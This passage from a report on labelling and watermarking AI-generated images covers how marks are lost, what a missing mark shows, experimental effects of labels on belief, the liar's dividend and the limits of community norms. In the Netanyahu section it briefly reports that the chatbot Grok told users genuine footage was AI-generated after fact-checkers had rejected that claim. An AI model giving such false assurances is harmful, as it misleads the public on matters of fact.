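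The losses compound at each stage. Suppose 70% of synthetic pictures come from generators that mark them, 70% of those marks survive until upload, and platforms label 61% of the pictures that still have a mark. Viewers would then see a label on about 30% of synthetic pictures. The two 70% figures are illustrative and may be too high.

### What a missing mark shows

Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures are synthetic, 30% of the synthetic ones carry a readable mark, and none of the real ones do. Of the 940 unmarked pictures, 140 are synthetic, so the absence of a mark lowers the chance that a picture is synthetic only from 20% to about 15%.

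In general, if *s* is the share of pictures that are synthetic and *m* is the share of those with a readable mark, then:

*chance that an unmarked picture is synthetic = s(1 − m) / (1 − sm)*

With *s* at 20%, better marking would change the result as follows:

| Synthetic pictures with a readable mark | Chance that an unmarked picture is synthetic |
|---|---|
| 30% | 15% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |

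The last row is less reassuring if the unmarked synthetic pictures are the deceptive ones. Suppose 20 of the 200 synthetic pictures are deliberate deceptions whose makers avoided marks, and the other 180 are marked. Deceptions make up 2% of the whole feed but 2.4% of the unmarked pictures (20 of 820), because marking has removed only harmless AI pictures from that group.

Viewers could learn more from a missing mark if most real pictures carried records, but *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that this would require a fairly stable online environment in which nobody is trying to defeat the system.

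### How labels change what people believe

Experiments support the Royal Society's warning that people would treat labels about origin as judgments about truth. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. Some people saw no labels, some saw correct ones, and others saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

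Labels on AI images made people slightly more likely to reject false claims, which they did 84.9% of the time with labels and 82.1% without. But where labels were in use, people were also more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, as in item B, and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (they scored 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without, where 0 is guesswork).

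*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found much the same in two experiments with 11,044 people. Labels on AI images reduced belief in political news posts even when the claims were true. A smaller experiment on science posts, described in The Debrief, also found that an AI label made correct information less credible, but it made misinformation more credible.

The *implied authenticity effect* is a gain in credibility for unlabelled items when others are labelled. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them with AI images, and asked whether each event had happened. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the event by 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels on some posts raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.057, about a fifth as much. This increase was clearer for real photographs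 than for unlabelled AI images, where it wasn't statistically significant. If that pattern is right, some of the effect is harmless, because people became more willing to believe real photographs, but the study was too small to be sure.

Other experiments on this effect have had mixed results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found it, but *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found no significant change in how people judged unlabelled headlines. *It Works When It Works* offers a plausible explanation. In that study, labels made unlabelled AI images seem more authentic but also made people more sceptical in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The effect on unlabelled items is probably real but small, and a platform that labels few of its AI pictures has more unlabelled fakes that could gain credibility from it.

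Labels also matter more for pictures than for arguments. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on misleading AI images reduced belief by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments, and willingness to share by 0.15 and 0.11. But in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6% of people who saw labels on public policy messages believed the labels, and the messages remained just as persuasive. This difference is reasonable, because a picture is evidence of an event only if a camera took it, while an argument can be good no matter who wrote it.

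### Source cues and AI labels

No published study seems to have directly compared telling people where a claim comes from with telling them that AI made it. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) came closest, showing 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph, with or without a credit, or a matching AI image, with or without a label. Neither the credit nor the label made much difference to how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter. People who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want it and rated the outlet lower, even when the photograph was real. However, only real photographs had credits and only AI images had labels, so the experiment can't show whether a credit or a label helps people more with the same image. It also measured demand and trust, not whether people could tell true claims from false ones.

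*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) compared ChatGPT's feedback on headlines with ratings from the news service Ground News. This feedback was an opinion about credibility, not a label of origin. LeeYouk tested a feed that showed how creators had used AI and how openly they had disclosed it in the past. The 15 viewers consulted this information, but a good disclosure record didn't always lead them to trust what the picture showed.

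A fairly simple experiment could compare source links and AI labels directly. Researchers could take a set of true and false posts, randomly add a link to the original source, an AI label, both or neither, and measure how well people tell true from false. They should also count how many people open the link, because a link that nobody opens works only as another label.

### When people dismiss real evidence as fake

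*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain from dismissing genuine evidence as fake. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then read a made-up denial. The tactic worked against written reports. In one experiment that Brookings describes, 44% of people who read about a scandal opposed supporting the politician, but only 32% to 34% did after a false claim of misinformation. Such claims were largely ineffective when people had seen video of the scandal.

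In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that the tactic could also work against video. They showed 182 people in Germany a real clip of an American politician slurring a speech, followed by either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. The two politicians in the study scored 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale of leadership ability after the false claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

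Much of this difference may arise because apologising hurts the politician by confirming that they did something wrong. The study had no group in which the politician stayed silent. The lie made people more likely to think the video was manipulated, but this explained only about a sixth of its advantage over the apology. The video experiments by Schiff and colleagues compared the lie with silence, so the two results don't really conflict. Together they suggest that falsely calling a video a deepfake is better for a politician than apologising, but often no better than staying silent.

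A false claim can have procedural value in court even if nobody believes it, presumably because the prosecution has to spend time answering it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander who is shown a video of an unlawful order and replies that somebody cloned the audio.

Widespread signing would help people with signed evidence and could hurt everyone else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as how likely a genuine recording would seem to be fake, judging only by its missing signature. As in the earlier photo feed example, this likelihood rises as more real photographs carry credentials, so a witness whose old phone can't sign recordings would become easier to dismiss.

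Evidence doesn't always end doubts about whether a video is real. After Netanyahu gave a press conference on 12 March 2026, people claimed that a frame that seemed to show him with six fingers proved he was dead and that Israel was using an AI double. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reports that one such post had nearly five million views. Fact-checkers, including Tuquero of PolitiFact, quickly rejected the claim. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM reports that the apparent sixth finger was the bulge of his palm, and that the chatbot Grok then told users the footage was AI-generated anyway.

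Netanyahu then posted a video from a café. The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026) reports that the café confirmed the visit to Reuters with its own photographs and surveillance footage, and that people kept looking for signs of AI. The café's footage was good evidence because it was independent of Netanyahu. A signature from the prime minister's office would have been less useful, because people who suspected a cover-up already distrusted that office.

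### Where community norms don't reach

A sourcing rule needs a place where others can see a claim and people with the authority to challenge it, and a private group chat has neither. Fact-checkers can't add notes to messages they can't see, and asking a relative for a source may cause an argument. One person LeeYouk interviewed had struggled to correct a parent who shared fabricated footage. A watermark has an advantage here because it can stay in a picture as people forward it, and a phone could in principle check for it without anyone else reading the conversation. But the picture would need to have a watermark, and the recipient's app would have to look for it.

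Entertainment feeds are public, but many posts in them don't make a definite claim. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a June 2025 audit of Instagram and TikTok in which about a quarter of the top search results for common hashtags contained AI content. Around half of that content had an AI label on TikTok, and less than a quarter on Instagram. Viewers don't expect a video of a whale surfacing beside a boat to cite a source. Lead Stories' *AI-Generated Videos Of Ships Encountering Whales Are Digital Fisherman's Tales* (2026) warns readers about the whole genre instead of checking every clip. This takes far less work but only helps people who see the warning.

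A clip made as entertainment can also be reposted as real. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of Susan Dell Dancing Was AI-Generated* (2026) concerns a video of the philanthropist that appeared on Instagram on 16 October with notices that it was AI. On 28 October an X account reposted it with the words "this isn't AI", and Lead Stories published its check the next day. Fact-checkers had little reason to examine the clip while it was honestly labelled, and by the time they did, it had reached a new audience.

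John Wihbey, who studies media at Northeastern University, argues that many people online no longer care whether content is authentic (*In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever*, 2025). If a fake fits what they already believe, showing them that it is fake won't change much. He concludes that technical fixes are futile unless institutions such as journalism, libraries and universities recover, because a certificate won't persuade people who distrust its issuer.

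Wihbey gives no figures for this indifference, and the experiments suggest it is far from complete. People believed images less when they had a label, and thought less of a news outlet when they suspected its picture was AI. However, asking people in a survey whether an event really happened reminds them to care about the answer, which an entertainment feed doesn't do. The replies to the Sudan recording, from people who weren't in an experiment, fit Wihbey's account better.

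If Wihbey is even partly right, indifference is a bigger problem for labels than for sourcing rules. A label works only if the viewer notices it and cares. Wikipedia's editors can remove an unsupported sentence before most readers see it, so those readers benefit even if they never think about authenticity. This protection applies only on Wikipedia and depends on enough editors continuing to care.
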